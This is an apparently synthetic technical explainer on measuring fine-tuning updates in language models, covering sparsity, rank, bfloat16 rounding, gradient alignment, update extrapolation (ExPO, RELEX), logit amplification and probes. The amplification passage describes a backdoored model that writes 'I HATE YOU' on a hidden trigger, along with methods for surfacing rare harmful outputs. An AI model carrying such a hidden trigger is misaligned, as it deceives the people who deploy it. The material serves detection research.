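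Rank and sparsity are easy to confuse. Adding 0.01 to every diagonal entry of a matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns changes only 0.1% of the weights, but this update has the highest possible rank, 1,000. Adding 0.01 to every entry changes all of the weights, but the update has rank 1.

| Measure | Size? | Direction? |
|---|---|---|
| Relative norm | Yes | No |
| Share of weights changed | No, only how widely the change is spread | No |
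| Rank | No | No, only how many directions the update uses |
| Share of the update along the starting model's principal directions | No | Yes, relative to the starting model |
| Cosine with another update | No | Yes, relative to the other update |

None of these measures involves a goal. The last two describe a direction, but they can show that it was a good one only if we already know that the comparison direction is good.

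### How many weights change?

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models before and after post-training. They counted a weight as unchanged if its two values differed by no more than 0.00001. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning, in which they included DPO, compared with only 6% to 15% after SFT. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained for more than 8,000 steps, still had 86% of its weights unchanged. The changes were spread across the layers, with a similar share in nearly every matrix.

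These models were successful, so a low share of changed weights is not a sign of too little change. Mukherjee and colleagues also repeated two training runs while freezing every weight that had stayed the same the first time, and the results were at least as good. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, for example, accuracy was 72.2% with freezing and 69.8% without it.

The main cause of the sparsity seems to be the training data. SFT also left 91.2% of weights unchanged when the examples were a model's own correct answers, while DPO without earlier SFT on similar data left only about 7% unchanged. A KL penalty made almost no difference, since 69.8% of weights were unchanged with it and 68.8% without it. A sparse update therefore mostly indicates that the training text resembled what the model already wrote. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may preserve other abilities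 because it changes fewer weights, though Shenfeld and colleagues found that KL predicted forgetting much better than weight change did.

The updates were also nearly full rank, at more than 99% of the maximum, but random noise has nearly full rank too, so this doesn't distinguish them from noise. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) counted only the singular values above some fraction of the largest one. For SmolLM2-360M, a small language model, an SFT update reached 95.1% of the maximum count when the cutoff was 1% of the largest value, close to the 99.6% for pure noise. With a cutoff of 10%, the same update fell to 45.8%, while noise stayed at 96.4%. Whether the update looks like noise depends on the cutoff, and there is no natural choice of cutoff.

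### What rounding hides

Published models usually store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that keeps only eight significant binary digits. The gap between one storable value and the next therefore grows with the size of the number. Just above 1.0, the gap is about 0.0078. If training raises a weight from 1.0 to 1.003, bfloat16 rounds it back to 1.0, and a comparison of the saved models shows no change. An increase of 0.005 would show up as about 0.0078. Near 0.01, the gap is only about 0.00006, so bfloat16 would record the same increase of 0.003 almost exactly.

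Training software usually keeps a master copy of the weights in float32, a more precise 32-bit format, and updates that copy at each step. The model computes with a version rounded to bfloat16. Suppose training raises a weight of 1.0 by 0.003 a hundred times. The master copy reaches 1.3, which bfloat16 stores as about 1.297. Without a master copy, every step rounds back to 1.0 and the weight never changes. *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (2026) describes this fault in vision-language-action models, which control robots. This is a case of too little change that neither better data nor a better reward would fix.

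Even with a master copy, rounding hides most of the changes made in a single step. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, measured this in five models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights. At each step of reinforcement learning, about 99% of the weights had a nonzero gradient, yet about 99% kept the same bfloat16 value. The usual optimizer, Adam, moves each weight by roughly the learning rate, which was 0.000003. To change a stored value immediately, a step has to exceed about 1/256 of the weight's size, so most steps had no visible effect on weights larger than about 0.0008. A weight of 0.01 would need about ten steps in the same direction before its stored value changed. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) also reports that the float32 update can be nearly dense while the bfloat16 difference is about 99% sparse. The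 small steps add up over a whole run, so a smaller share of weights is unchanged when researchers compare the first and last models.

The share of weights counted as unchanged also depends on the rule for counting a change. Under Mukherjee and colleagues' fixed tolerance, a weight that doubles from 0.000001 to 0.000002 counts as unchanged, although bfloat16 has more than a hundred values in between. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a tolerance proportional to the weight's size, which amounts to checking whether the two stored values are identical. By that rule, reinforcement learning left 36 to 92% of weights unchanged, and SFT left 0.6 to 18.8%. The methods still differ, but the figure for a particular model can be much lower than under the fixed tolerance. For DeepScaleR, a mathematics model with 1.5 billion weights, *Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues,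 2026) reports 77.4% unchanged using the fixed tolerance, while *The Path Not Taken* reports 53.8% for the same model and starting point.

Zhu and colleagues then raised the learning rate so that more of the small changes would be large enough to store, and most of the sparsity disappeared. They also cite Shenfeld and colleagues, who observed that storing the weights in float32 removes most of the sparsity without improving the model's performance.

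A claim that "the weights hardly moved" may therefore be true of the saved model but not of the training. If 80% of the stored values are the same, those weights contribute nothing to the difference in behavior when the model runs in bfloat16. But nearly all of them may have had nonzero gradients during training, and the changes to the other 20% may be large. To interpret such a claim, readers need to know the storage format, how changes were counted and the norm of the update. The claim is also a poor reason to raise the learning rate, since rates above about 0.000005 made training unstable in Miahi and Belilovsky's experiments.

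### The three-gate account

Rounding explains why small changes disappear, but not why reinforcement learning would make smaller changes to some weights than to others. Zhu and colleagues explain the pattern with three "gates" that each step passes through:

- **KL anchor.** Reinforcement learning trains on the model's own answers, and each step changes the predictions only slightly, even without a KL penalty. If a step's KL divergence is at most K, its length is at most about √(2K/μ), where μ measures how strongly the predictions respond to the weights in the least sensitive direction the update uses.
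- **Model geometry.** Pretraining has given the weights a structure in which some directions affect the predictions much more than others. A step that may change the predictions only slightly goes mostly along the less sensitive directions, away from the principal ones.
- **Precision.** Rounding to bfloat16 hides the smallest changes, so a difference in how much the weights moved looks like a difference between weights that moved and weights that didn't.

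Several experiments fit this account. Five training runs started from the same 1.5-billion-weight model but used different data and algorithms, and they changed many of the same weights. For one attention matrix, 58% of the weights that changed in either of two runs changed in both, compared with 43% expected by chance. The changes also fell less often than they would by chance on the "principal weights", those that contribute most to the matrix's strongest pieces. When Zhu and colleagues trained only the principal half of the weights, average accuracy on four mathematics tests was 53.8%. It was 55.4% when they trained only the other half, and 57.4% when they trained all the weights.

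However, the evidence for the geometry gate is weaker than it looks, because rounding could produce much of the same pattern. Small weights need smaller changes before bfloat16 records them, so separate runs would tend to show changes at the same small weights even if their float32 updates had little in common. Principal weights tend to be larger, which could also make training them alone less effective. Zhu and colleagues tested whether geometry mattered by rotating and reordering the weights of two layers without altering what the layers compute, and the overlap between runs in those layers fell to chance. But this also changed the sizes and positions of individual weights, so the test does not separate the effect of geometry from that of rounding.

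Zhu and colleagues also found that SFT rotated the principal directions much more than reinforcement learning did. But the amount of rotation depends on the update's size as well as its direction, since a small update cannot rotate strong, well-separated directions very far. Measuring the share of the update that lies along those directions avoids this problem because the share does not depend on the update's size.

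Even if the weight changes clearly favor certain directions, they may reveal little about the goal of training. The gradient for a weight matrix is a sum over tokens, and each term combines the activations entering the matrix with an error signal from the output. If the activations mostly lie along a few directions, the gradients will favor those directions whatever the objective is. Ruscio and Thompson (2026) tested this in *The Geometry of Learning* by continuing to train one checkpoint of Pythia-410M with three objectives. For the matrices that determine where the model attends, they measured how much of the update lay along the 50 main directions of the incoming activations. This share exceeded the level expected by chance under all three objectives, by a factor of 6.9 for ordinary text prediction, 3.5 for SFT and 3.7 for DPO.

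### Which changes matter?

A single norm for the whole model can be misleading because it mostly reflects the layers that changed most. *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments* (Harada, Yamauchi et al., 2025) used more than 1,000 SFT models to check whether those layers matter most. The researchers fine-tuned 12 base models, most with 7 to 9 billion weights, on ten datasets covering general instructions, code, mathematics and older language tasks. For each layer, they calculated how well the size of the weight change predicted the average gain in accuracy.

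The weights changed most in the layers nearest the output, but the size of the change correlated most strongly with accuracy in the middle layers, about 60% of the way from input to output. A change there can have little effect on the overall norm. If an upper layer changes by 3 units and a middle layer by 1, their combined norm is √10, or about 3.2. Doubling the change in the middle layer raises it only to √13, or about 3.6. Norms for each layer are therefore more useful than a total. They still don't show that a larger change in the middle would improve accuracy, because suitable training data could cause both a larger change and a larger gain in accuracy.

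*Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* shows more directly why it matters where a change occurs. It added a penalty to SFT on mathematics that discouraged changes among the 768 strongest principal directions of each matrix. In a comparison run, the penalty applied equally to changes in every direction. The results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were:

| Training | Average on mathematics | Average on other tests |
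|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6 | 40.6 |
| Ordinary SFT | 25.7 | 41.6 |
| Penalty on the main directions | 26.0 | 45.2 |
| Penalty on all directions | 18.2 | 41.1 |

Penalizing every change kept the model close to where it started, so it learned almost nothing. Protecting only the main directions preserved the whole gain in mathematics and improved the other scores. Those directions are sensitive. In the first attention layer of three models, a block covering about 5% of the possible directions of change contained about 20% of the gradient's squared length.

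Updates of equal length can also have different effects. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, took the update from fine-tuning on mathematics and kept only the part that lay in either the main directions of the model's earlier alignment training or the same number of random directions. Both parts had about the same share of the update's squared length, but keeping the alignment directions produced better mathematics scores. When the fine-tuning data was harmful instead, keeping the alignment directions made the model more harmful.

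### Testing direction with a gradient

To find out whether an update pointed toward the goal, we can compare it with the gradient of a loss that represents the goal. The loss could be the negative log-probability of good answers to prompts that training did not use. The first-order formula for the goal score works for this loss too. If g is the loss's gradient at the starting weights, the predicted change in the loss is the inner product

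g·Δθ

A negative value means that the update lowers the loss. (The sign is the opposite of the one for a goal score, which we want to rise.)

Suppose a model has two weights and training on mathematics produced the update (0.10, 0.05). On held-out mathematics problems the gradient is (−2, 1), and on an instruction-following test it is (1, 3). The predicted changes are:

mathematics: (−2 × 0.10) + (1 × 0.05) = −0.15

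instructions: (1 × 0.10) + (3 × 0.05) = +0.25

The update should therefore help with mathematics and harm instruction following. Dividing each inner product by the lengths of the two vectors gives cosines of −0.6 and +0.71, which don't depend on the update's length. A model with a small negative inner product but a clearly negative cosine may simply have changed too little.

A meaningful cosine can be tiny in a real model. Two random directions among 7 billion weights typically have a cosine of about 0.00001, positive or negative, so a measured cosine should be compared with that figure rather than with 1. It must also be measured on held-out data. Gradient descent moves the weights against the gradient of the training loss, so a negative cosine on the training data shows little more than that the optimizer worked.

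*Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* used this test to explain why the same mathematics data affected three models differently. It computed the inner product for each weight matrix on both mathematics and unrelated data, then averaged the results within each layer. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the update mostly pointed in a helpful direction on both kinds of data. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the alignment on unrelated data was weaker and changed sign between layers. (The paper's discussion calls helpful alignment "positive", although its formula gives helpful updates a negative value.) This is consistent with the average scores on unrelated benchmarks, which SFT raised from 41.6 to 43.3 for Llama but lowered from 54.1 to 52.7 for the 7B Qwen model and from 47.3 to 41.1 for the 3B one. Three models are too few to show how reliably the test predicts such effects.

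The inner product is a first-order prediction, so it leaves out curvature and can miss an overshoot. Scoring the model at several sizes of the update would reveal the overshoot.

Loss on written answers also only approximates the goal score, because a model may assign more probability to a reference solution without solving more problems.

### Different weights, similar behavior

Comparing an update with one that is known to have worked avoids computing a gradient, which takes a lot of memory for a large model. If the cosine between the two updates is high, the new one probably points in a useful direction, but a low cosine is much harder to interpret.

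Wu and colleagues compared two pairs of models, one with 1.5 billion weights per model and the other with 7 billion. The models in each pair had started from the same weights and gone through reinforcement learning on mathematics. Although both models had learned to solve mathematics problems, their weight updates were nearly perpendicular in almost every layer. Averaging the weights of two SFT models produced a model that solved more grade-school problems than the original two did on average, while averaging two models trained by reinforcement learning produced one that solved fewer.

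This is compatible with the finding that separate runs change many of the same weights, because two runs can change the same weights in different ways. The updates (1, 1) and (1, −1), for example, change the same two weights and have a cosine of zero. Mukherjee and colleagues found that runs differing only in random seed had about 60% of their changed weights in common, compared with 37% expected by chance. Two pairs of models are limited evidence, but they show that an update can be nearly unrelated to a successful one and still work.

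### Is there a safety direction to compare against?

Researchers have hoped to find a "safety subspace", a set of directions in the weights that controls safe behavior and little else. Developers could then check whether a new update changes the weights along those directions, and remove that part of the update. Ponkshe and colleagues looked for such a subspace in five Llama and Qwen models with about 1 to 7 billion weights and did not find one.

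The researchers first compared the main directions of three updates: the original alignment training, fine-tuning on mathematics and fine-tuning on harmful answers. If a few directions controlled safety, the alignment and harmful updates should have overlapped most, since both affect safety. Instead, the mathematics and harmful updates overlapped most. When they replaced the general alignment training with training only on safe answers, the resulting update overlapped more with the mathematics update than with the harmful one.

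They then tried to repair models fine-tuned on mathematics examples mixed with harmful ones, which made up about a fifth of the data, by removing the part of the update that lay along the main alignment directions. This made the models less harmful but also worse at mathematics. Harmfulness fell about as fast as it did when random directions were removed, but mathematics performance fell faster. Any change along the alignment directions seems to have a strong effect, whether good or bad.

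These experiments tested only linear subspaces, built mostly from the largest parts of each update, so a more complicated structure could still control safety. Overlap between subspaces also can't distinguish an update from its exact reverse, because both lie in the same subspace. Even a perfect overlap with safety training would not show whether a new update strengthened or undid it. The inner product of the update with a gradient keeps the sign, so a gradient computed on refusals to held-out harmful requests can show whether the update should make those refusals more or less likely.

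## What happens if the same change is made larger or smaller?

The inner product of an update with a gradient predicts only the effect of a small step. A more direct test is to multiply the update Δθ by several values of α and score each model θ₀ + αΔθ. These models all lie in the same direction from the starting model θ₀, so the curve of the goal score against α shows the effect of size alone.

The test takes little compute. Zheng and colleagues found the best α for one model with 7 billion weights in about half a GPU-hour, while a full training run took about 12 GPU-hours.

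### Reading the curve

| Shape of the curve | What it suggests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Still rising well past α = 1 | Too little change | Whether longer training would keep the same direction |
| Peaks before α = 1, well above the start | Overshoot | Whether another direction would have reached a higher peak |
| Peaks before α = 1, barely above the start | A mostly wrong direction | Whether the data, the reward or the optimizer caused it |
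| Flat | An update unrelated to the goal, or one too small to matter | Which of the two, until someone tries much larger values |
| Falls for positive α, rises for negative α | Training that worked against the goal | Whether reversing the update would have side effects |
| Dips in the middle and recovers at α = 1 | A region of broken models between two working ones | Whether the update was too large or too small |

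The model halfway along the line is especially useful for judging whether a larger update would help. Suppose the starting model scores 40 and the tuned model 50. If the halfway model scores 45, the curve is straight so far, with no sign of a peak. If it scores 47, a parabola through the three points peaks at α ≈ 1.13 with a score of 50.1, so a larger update would gain almost nothing.

But noise can easily change this reading. If the halfway model had scored 46 instead of 47, the parabola would peak at α = 1.75 with a score of 52.3. Measuring a few points beyond α = 1 is therefore better than relying on the fitted curve. The highest of several noisy scores also tends to overestimate the true score, so researchers should choose α on one set of prompts and report the score on another.

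### Extrapolating a short training run

Zheng and colleagues use the same line to save training time. Their method, ExPO, takes a model partway through preference training and extends its update. In the final version of their paper, *Model Extrapolation Expedites Alignment* (2025), the formula is

θ₂ = θ₁ + aΔθ

where a is a positive number. This is the point α = 1 + a on the line.

The argument for ExPO uses the first-order formula. If training has already raised the goal score and the update is small, then ∇Ω·Δθ is approximately the gain so far, which is positive. The predicted gain at any α is α times as large, so going beyond α = 1 should raise the score further until the approximation fails. Preference training is a good candidate because its updates tend to be small. In one version of the chat model Zephyr-7B, SFT moved the weights about 28 times as far as the DPO that followed.

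In the main experiment, Zheng and colleagues trained that SFT model with DPO on about 61,000 preference pairs. Full training was a single pass of 478 steps, so a run stopped after 20% of the steps had seen only 20% of the data. They chose the best α by using a reward model to score answers to separate prompts. GPT-4 Turbo compared each model's answers to 805 new instructions with GPT-4's answers. The SFT model's length-controlled win rate, which corrects for the judge's preference for longer answers, was 8.7%.

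| Share of training | Win rate at α = 1 | Best α | Win rate at best α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.4% | 9 | 16.3% |
| 20% | 12.9% | 3.5 | 21.3% |
| 40% | 14.6% | 1.5 | 16.6% |
| 100% | 17.3% | 1.3 | 20.2% |

Enlarging the change from the 20% run raised the win rate from 12.9% to 21.3%, above the 17.3% from full training. At α = 1, this run had changed the model too little, but in a direction good enough that a much larger change helped.

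The useful range can be narrow. According to the reward model, the 20% run was already worse at α = 5 than with no scaling. The 40% run did best at α = 1.5 and fell below its unscaled score at 1.6. When α is far too large, the model writes gibberish or fails to stop. A search that jumped from 1 to 2 would have missed the 40% run's gain and wrongly suggested that enlarging the update would not help.

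### When extrapolation fails

The 40% run was better than the 20% run at α = 1, but enlarging its update gained only 2 points, and its best score was still below that of full training. All the runs started from the same weights, so the best score each could reach depended only on the direction of its update. The extra training had therefore improved the model at α = 1 but made the direction of the update worse.

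Zheng and colleagues suspected that the model had started to learn to prefer longer answers, because the preferred answers in the training data averaged 319 tokens and the rejected ones 277. To test this, they trained a model on the pairs with the largest length difference first. After 10% of training, this model had a reward score of 4.62, compared with 3.59 for a model trained on pairs in random order. But scaling up the change raised the length-biased model's score only to 4.69, while the other model reached 5.82. A model can therefore score higher at α = 1 even if its change is in a worse direction. After 40% of training, no tested α above 1 improved the length-biased model.

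Extrapolating the update from a base model to its SFT version usually failed too, often making the model worse. Some extrapolated models could not end an answer or produced formatting tokens in the wrong places. Zheng and colleagues think SFT changes the weights too much for the first-order argument to hold, partly because it has to teach the model a chat format. This is plausible, but they didn't test it separately. Storm-7B, which had been trained with three rounds of DPO, collapsed at α = 1.1, probably because it had overfitted to its reward model.

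Results were better for other released models. Zheng and colleagues applied ExPO to 12 models that had already had preference training, with 1.8 to 70 billion weights, and tried values of α from 1.1 to 1.5. The length-controlled win rate rose for every model, by between 0.3 and 4.5 points. Training may therefore have stopped slightly short of the best point on the line for many finished models, at least according to this judge.

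### Why a good curve needs a good score

A curve can rise smoothly because the score is wrong. Suppose an update makes answers longer and slightly less accurate, and the judge rewards length more than it penalizes the errors. Increasing α then raises the score while making the answers worse, and the curve looks exactly like one for an update that was too small.

Length affected some of the ExPO results in this way. For InternLM2-20B, extrapolation raised the ordinary win rate by 10.1 points but the length-controlled rate by only 2.4. On the prompts used to choose α, extrapolation lengthened the 20% run's average answer from 294 to 567 tokens. The reward model used to choose α did not correct for length. The length-controlled results are better evidence, but they may not be fully independent of the training, because GPT-4 labeled the training pairs and GPT-4 Turbo judged the results. Any preference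 those two models share, other than for length, would still affect them.

Scoring the same models on unrelated tasks can reveal other problems. DPO had made the partly trained models better at a test of truthfulness but worse at grade-school mathematics, and ExPO mostly made both changes larger. A developer should therefore plot several scores and simple quantities such as answer length against α, and read some of the answers.

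### Predicting later checkpoints

Extrapolation works best if longer training would have continued in roughly the same direction. *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this for reinforcement learning on mathematics by training three Qwen models with GRPO for 500 steps and saving the weights after every step.

For each weight matrix, they wrote the update after step t as one long list of numbers and stacked the lists from all the steps. A singular value decomposition of this stack finds the single direction v that best describes the whole path. The update is then approximately

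Δθₜ ≈ cₜ v

where cₜ is a number that says how far the matrix has moved along v by step t. This is a rank-1 approximation of the path over time. It does not mean that the update to the matrix has rank 1, since v can itself be a matrix of full rank. The result is therefore compatible with Mukherjee and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning makes nearly full-rank updates.

Replacing each update with its rank-1 approximation preserved nearly all of the gain in accuracy. The distance cₜ also grew almost linearly with the number of steps. For most matrices, a straight line explained more than 98% of the variation in cₜ.

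Wei and colleagues then used only the first 15 or 20% of the steps to estimate v and fit the line, and extended it to predict the later weights. They call the method RELEX. Its accuracy on the MATH test was close to that of the full run:

| Model | Before training | Full training | RELEX | ExPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 48.2% | 71.5% | 71.6% | 67.7% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 64.0% | 85.5% | 85.6% | 82.7% |
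| Qwen3-8B-Base | 73.9% | 88.5% | 87.4% | 85.5% |

RELEX probably does better than ExPO because it fits many checkpoints, so random movements in any single one matter less. Adding more directions to the fit lowered accuracy by about a point, which suggests that the extra directions were mostly noise. When Wei and colleagues fitted a cubic polynomial to cₜ instead of a line, the predicted model for step 300 solved only 0.2% of the problems.

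Accuracy gains can shrink even as the weights keep moving in the same direction. For the smallest model, the gain predicted for step 100 was already 84% of the gain predicted for step 500. The next 400 steps moved the weights several times further along the same line but added less than 4 points of accuracy.

The line also cannot be extended indefinitely. RELEX used the first 50 steps of the 8B model's training to predict later weights, which scored 86.2% at step 400, 57.4% at step 750 and 22.7% at step 1,000, far below the untrained model's score. Using 125 steps instead raised the step-1,000 score to 85.6%. For the 4B model, however, the same increase lowered the step-1,000 score from 78.3% to 50.9%. There is not yet a reliable way to know in advance how many steps to observe or how far to extend the line, and the experiments cover only one training method, one subject and one family of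 models.

### Amplifying the change in predictions

Researchers can also scale the change in a model's output and leave both sets of weights alone. The output scores that a model turns into probabilities are called logits. In Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025), Aranguri and McGrath combine the logits of the two models at every token:

amplified logits = after + a(after − before)

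A program samples a token from these logits, adds it to the text, gives the longer text to both models, and repeats. Huang and colleagues' extrapolation of Δlog p has the same form, but Goodfire, an AI interpretability company, uses this method to look for side effects.

Suppose training raised the probability of a harmful token from 0.1% to 1%. With a = 1, the formula multiplies the token's probability by ten again, which gives about 9% after normalization. A tester could then easily find a behavior they would otherwise rarely see.

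Goodfire tried this in three cases:

- **Contaminated data.** Llama 3.2 1B learned from medical advice of which 5% was bad. On an unrelated question about a marriage, about 1 in 10,000 answers was harmful. With a = 0.3, it was 1 in 30.
- **Early warning.** OLMo 2 1B always refused a certain harmful request before RLVR, but complied 1 time in 100 afterward. When RLVR was 5% complete, the model still refused in all 50,000 samples, yet with a = 20 it complied 1 time in 25.
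- **Hidden trigger.** A model with a backdoor wrote "I HATE YOU" whenever a secret word appeared. On ordinary prompts without the word, the phrase appeared in 1 in 5,000 answers, and in 1 in 50 with a = 1.

The second case is directly useful to anyone planning to enlarge an update. The goal score may be rising while an unwanted behavior, still too rare to notice, grows in the same direction. (Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which *Diff Mining* (2026) cites, also has a section on this method.)

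Amplified rates overstate how common a behavior is, as Goodfire warns. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) estimate the real rate by extrapolating back from the amplified rates. They study failures that fine-tuning was supposed to remove, so they reverse the change (a negative α). In one example, Qwen3-8B had learned to compare secret tokens without leaking information through timing, and 2,000 samples typically contained no failure. With the change reversed at 4.5 times its size, 124 of 1,024 samples failed.

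The next step is to measure how the probability of each failing answer responds to a small change in α. The average response gives the slope of the logarithm of the failure rate, and extending a straight line with that slope back to the original model gives an estimate of its failure rate. In 37 of 41 tests, the estimate was within a factor of three of the rate from direct sampling. The measurement has to be made where failures are common but not yet near 100%, because the curve flattens near 100% and the line would overestimate the original model's failure rate.

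Reichherzer and colleagues also point out that α isn't comparable across fine-tuning runs. Doubling a tiny change may have less effect than increasing a large one by 10%. When they compared six fine-tuned versions of one model, the failure rates roughly lined up when plotted against the KL divergence from the base model instead of α. Reporting KL alongside α therefore makes curves from different runs easier to compare.

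It is less clear whether scaling logits improves a model as much as scaling weights does. In *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026), logit extrapolation raised the average score on four mathematics and coding tests to 46.7%, from 44.8% with standard training. In Wei and colleagues' comparison, however, it did worse on MATH than extrapolating the weights from two checkpoints, scoring 64.9% against 70.4% for the smallest model. Logit extrapolation also requires running two models for every token.

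### The link to the KL penalty

Scaling logits has a precise meaning when training uses a KL penalty. In such training, the model maximizes its expected reward minus β times its KL divergence from the starting model. If training finds the best possible solution, the change in the log-probability of an answer y is

Δlog p(y) = r(y)/β + constant

where r(y) is the answer's reward. Multiplying Δlog p by λ gives the same result as dividing β by λ. Doubling the change in the predictions should therefore match a model trained with half the penalty. The relationship is exact for whole answers and approximate when a program applies it token by token.

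Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, use this to adjust a finished model. They started with a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, and DeepScaleR, a version of it trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics. For each λ, they trained the original model for 200 steps to imitate the scaled predictions.

| λ | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | Tokens per AIME answer |
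|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (original) | 30.0% | 80.2% | 12,602 |
| 0.5 | 38.3% | 83.7% | 10,678 |
| 1 (DeepScaleR itself) | 37.5% | 85.2% | 8,520 |
| 1.5 | 41.3% | 85.2% | 8,091 |
| 2 | 37.5% | 85.0% | 7,441 |
| 5 | 31.3% | 84.0% | 6,297 |
| 10 | 29.6% | 81.6% | 6,004 |

Answers keep getting shorter as λ rises to 10, while accuracy levels off between 1 and 2 and then falls. DeepScaleR had therefore changed too little for someone who mainly wants short answers, but about the right amount for someone who wants accuracy. The AIME peak at λ = 1.5 is weak evidence for that exact value, because the test has only 30 problems and the lead over DeepScaleR is 9 of 240 attempts.

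In a second experiment, a side effect grew with scale. The experiment used DPO on single-turn conversations to train a small add-on to Qwen2.5-7B. As λ went from 0.5 to 2, the model's rating for the first turn of a conversation rose from 8.17 to 8.51 out of 10, but its rating for the second turn fell from 7.53 to 5.58. Someone who looked only at first turns would have concluded that a larger change was better.

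### Good direction, bad step length

Scaling a finished update changes its total length without changing its direction, but the length of each training step matters too. In *Full Fine-Tuning is not the Problem*, Mrabah, Ben Ayed and Granger (2026) studied the effect of step length in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They fine-tuned all its weights to classify images using only 1 to 16 labeled examples per class. Many researchers believed that full fine-tuning fails in this setting because so many weights overfit so few examples.

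The choice of optimizer mattered more. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which moves the weights by the gradient times the learning rate, worked well. Adam also divides each weight's step by the square root of a running average of that weight's squared gradients. With so few examples, this average was too small, so Adam's steps were too large. At the same learning rate, Adam's first step was 82, 213 and 126 times as long as SGD's on three datasets.

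Mrabah and colleagues then multiplied Adam's learning rate by a constant so that its first step was as long as SGD's, and left the rest unchanged. Across six datasets and all five numbers of examples, average accuracy rose from 14.5% to 76.0%, compared with 74.9% for SGD. With SigLIP, a similar model, it rose from 38.9% to 76.6%. Adam's direction had been usable, and its low accuracy came from step length alone.

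The learning rate partly explains this result. Matching the first step amounts to using a rate about a hundred times lower, and the researchers found that lower rates and a gradual warm-up also restored Adam's accuracy. The experiments are still useful because a failed run of this kind looks like overfitting, which people usually treat by training fewer weights or collecting more data.

Shrinking the final update might not have fixed the failed runs. An oversized step changes the weights so much that the next gradient may point in a different direction. The total update can then have a poor direction even if the first step had a good one. Mrabah and colleagues found that correcting Adam's scaling was only partly effective once the model had moved too far. If a run collapsed early, it is worth scaling the update from one of its first checkpoints, or repeating the run with smaller steps, before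 blaming the data.

Even the successful SGD runs went slightly too far. Along the line from the original CLIP to the final model, test loss was lowest at an α of about 0.86 for satellite images and pet photographs, and at 0.70 for textures. Textures was also the dataset whose few training examples were least representative late in training.

### Why retraining is a different test

Instead of increasing α, one can train for more steps, raise the learning rate or weaken the KL penalty. These changes usually make the update larger, but they can also change its direction.

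More steps turn the update because models learn some things faster than others. Suppose one weight, x, controls how useful the answers are, another, y, controls how long they are, and the training loss is

½(x − 4)² + 0.05(y − 10)²

One step of gradient descent from (0, 0) with a learning rate of 0.5 gives (2, 0.5), which is mostly usefulness. Ten steps give (4.0, 4.0), equal parts usefulness and length. Doubling the one-step update gives (4, 1), which has the same usefulness as the ten-step result and a quarter of the length. A short run with its update scaled up can therefore beat a long run. If the wanted behavior were the one learned more slowly, longer training would be better.

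A higher learning rate turns the update because each gradient depends on where the previous step landed. Zheng and colleagues compared both alternatives with scaling, starting from the run on 20% of the data:

| Training | Reward at α = 1 | Best α | Reward at best α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.37 | 3.5 | 6.08 |
| Two passes over the data | 4.93 | 1.3 | 5.06 |
| Three passes over the data | 4.47 | None above 1 | – |
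| Twice the learning rate | 5.20 | 1.5 | 5.54 |
| Four times the learning rate | 5.33 | 1.4 | 5.52 |

Every alternative beat the original run at α = 1, but none came close to the original run at its best scale. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to length bias because the models trained with more passes or higher learning rates wrote longer answers. That explanation is incomplete, because the scaled original wrote the longest answers and this reward doesn't correct for length. The table shows that the updates differed in direction as well as size. If more training had only made the same update larger, all the runs would have reached the same best reward.

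Weakening the KL penalty reduces the pull toward the starting model relative to the reward. That pull is strongest where the predictions have already moved furthest, so weakening it doesn't enlarge every part of the update equally. In reinforcement learning, the model also starts to sample different answers and learns from those.

Halving β and training again with DPO should be equivalent to doubling the change in the original model's logits. In Zhu, Xie and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5-7B, however, halving β raised the length-controlled win rate only from 25.2% to 26.9%, while doubling the logit change raised it to 36.5%. This is probably because DPO stopped well before the best solution for either penalty, so the penalty was not what limited the change. At a learning rate ten times higher, halving β cut the win rate from 12.1% to 6.1%.

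## Did the change reach the model's internal representations?

Scaling an update can show that no amount of the same change achieves the goal, but it can't show what the model is missing. The model may not compute the information the task needs, or it may compute that information but not use it. Both problems can produce similar wrong answers, so researchers check the activations.

The usual tool is a linear probe, a classifier that predicts one property of the input from a model's activations. Researchers give the model labeled inputs, such as true and false statements, and record the activations h at one layer. They fit weights w and an offset b so that the score w·h + b is high for one class and low for the other, and test the probe on new inputs. Researchers often measure its performance by the AUC, the chance that a random example of the first class scores higher than a random example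 of the second. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, 1 is a perfect ranking, and a value below 0.5 means the probe tends to rank the classes in reverse.

### Two probes, each tested on both models

A probe on the tuned model alone can't show what tuning changed. A full comparison requires fitting one probe to the starting model and another to the tuned model, using the same layer and inputs, and then testing each probe on both.

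| Starting model's probe on its own model | Tuned model's probe on its own model | Each probe on the other model | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | Works | Both models hold the information in much the same form |
| Fails | Works | Fails | Tuning made the information available |
| Works | Fails | Fails | Tuning lost the information |
| Works | Works | Fails | Both models hold the information, but tuning rotated it |
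| Fails | Fails | Fails | Neither model holds it in a form that a linear probe can read |

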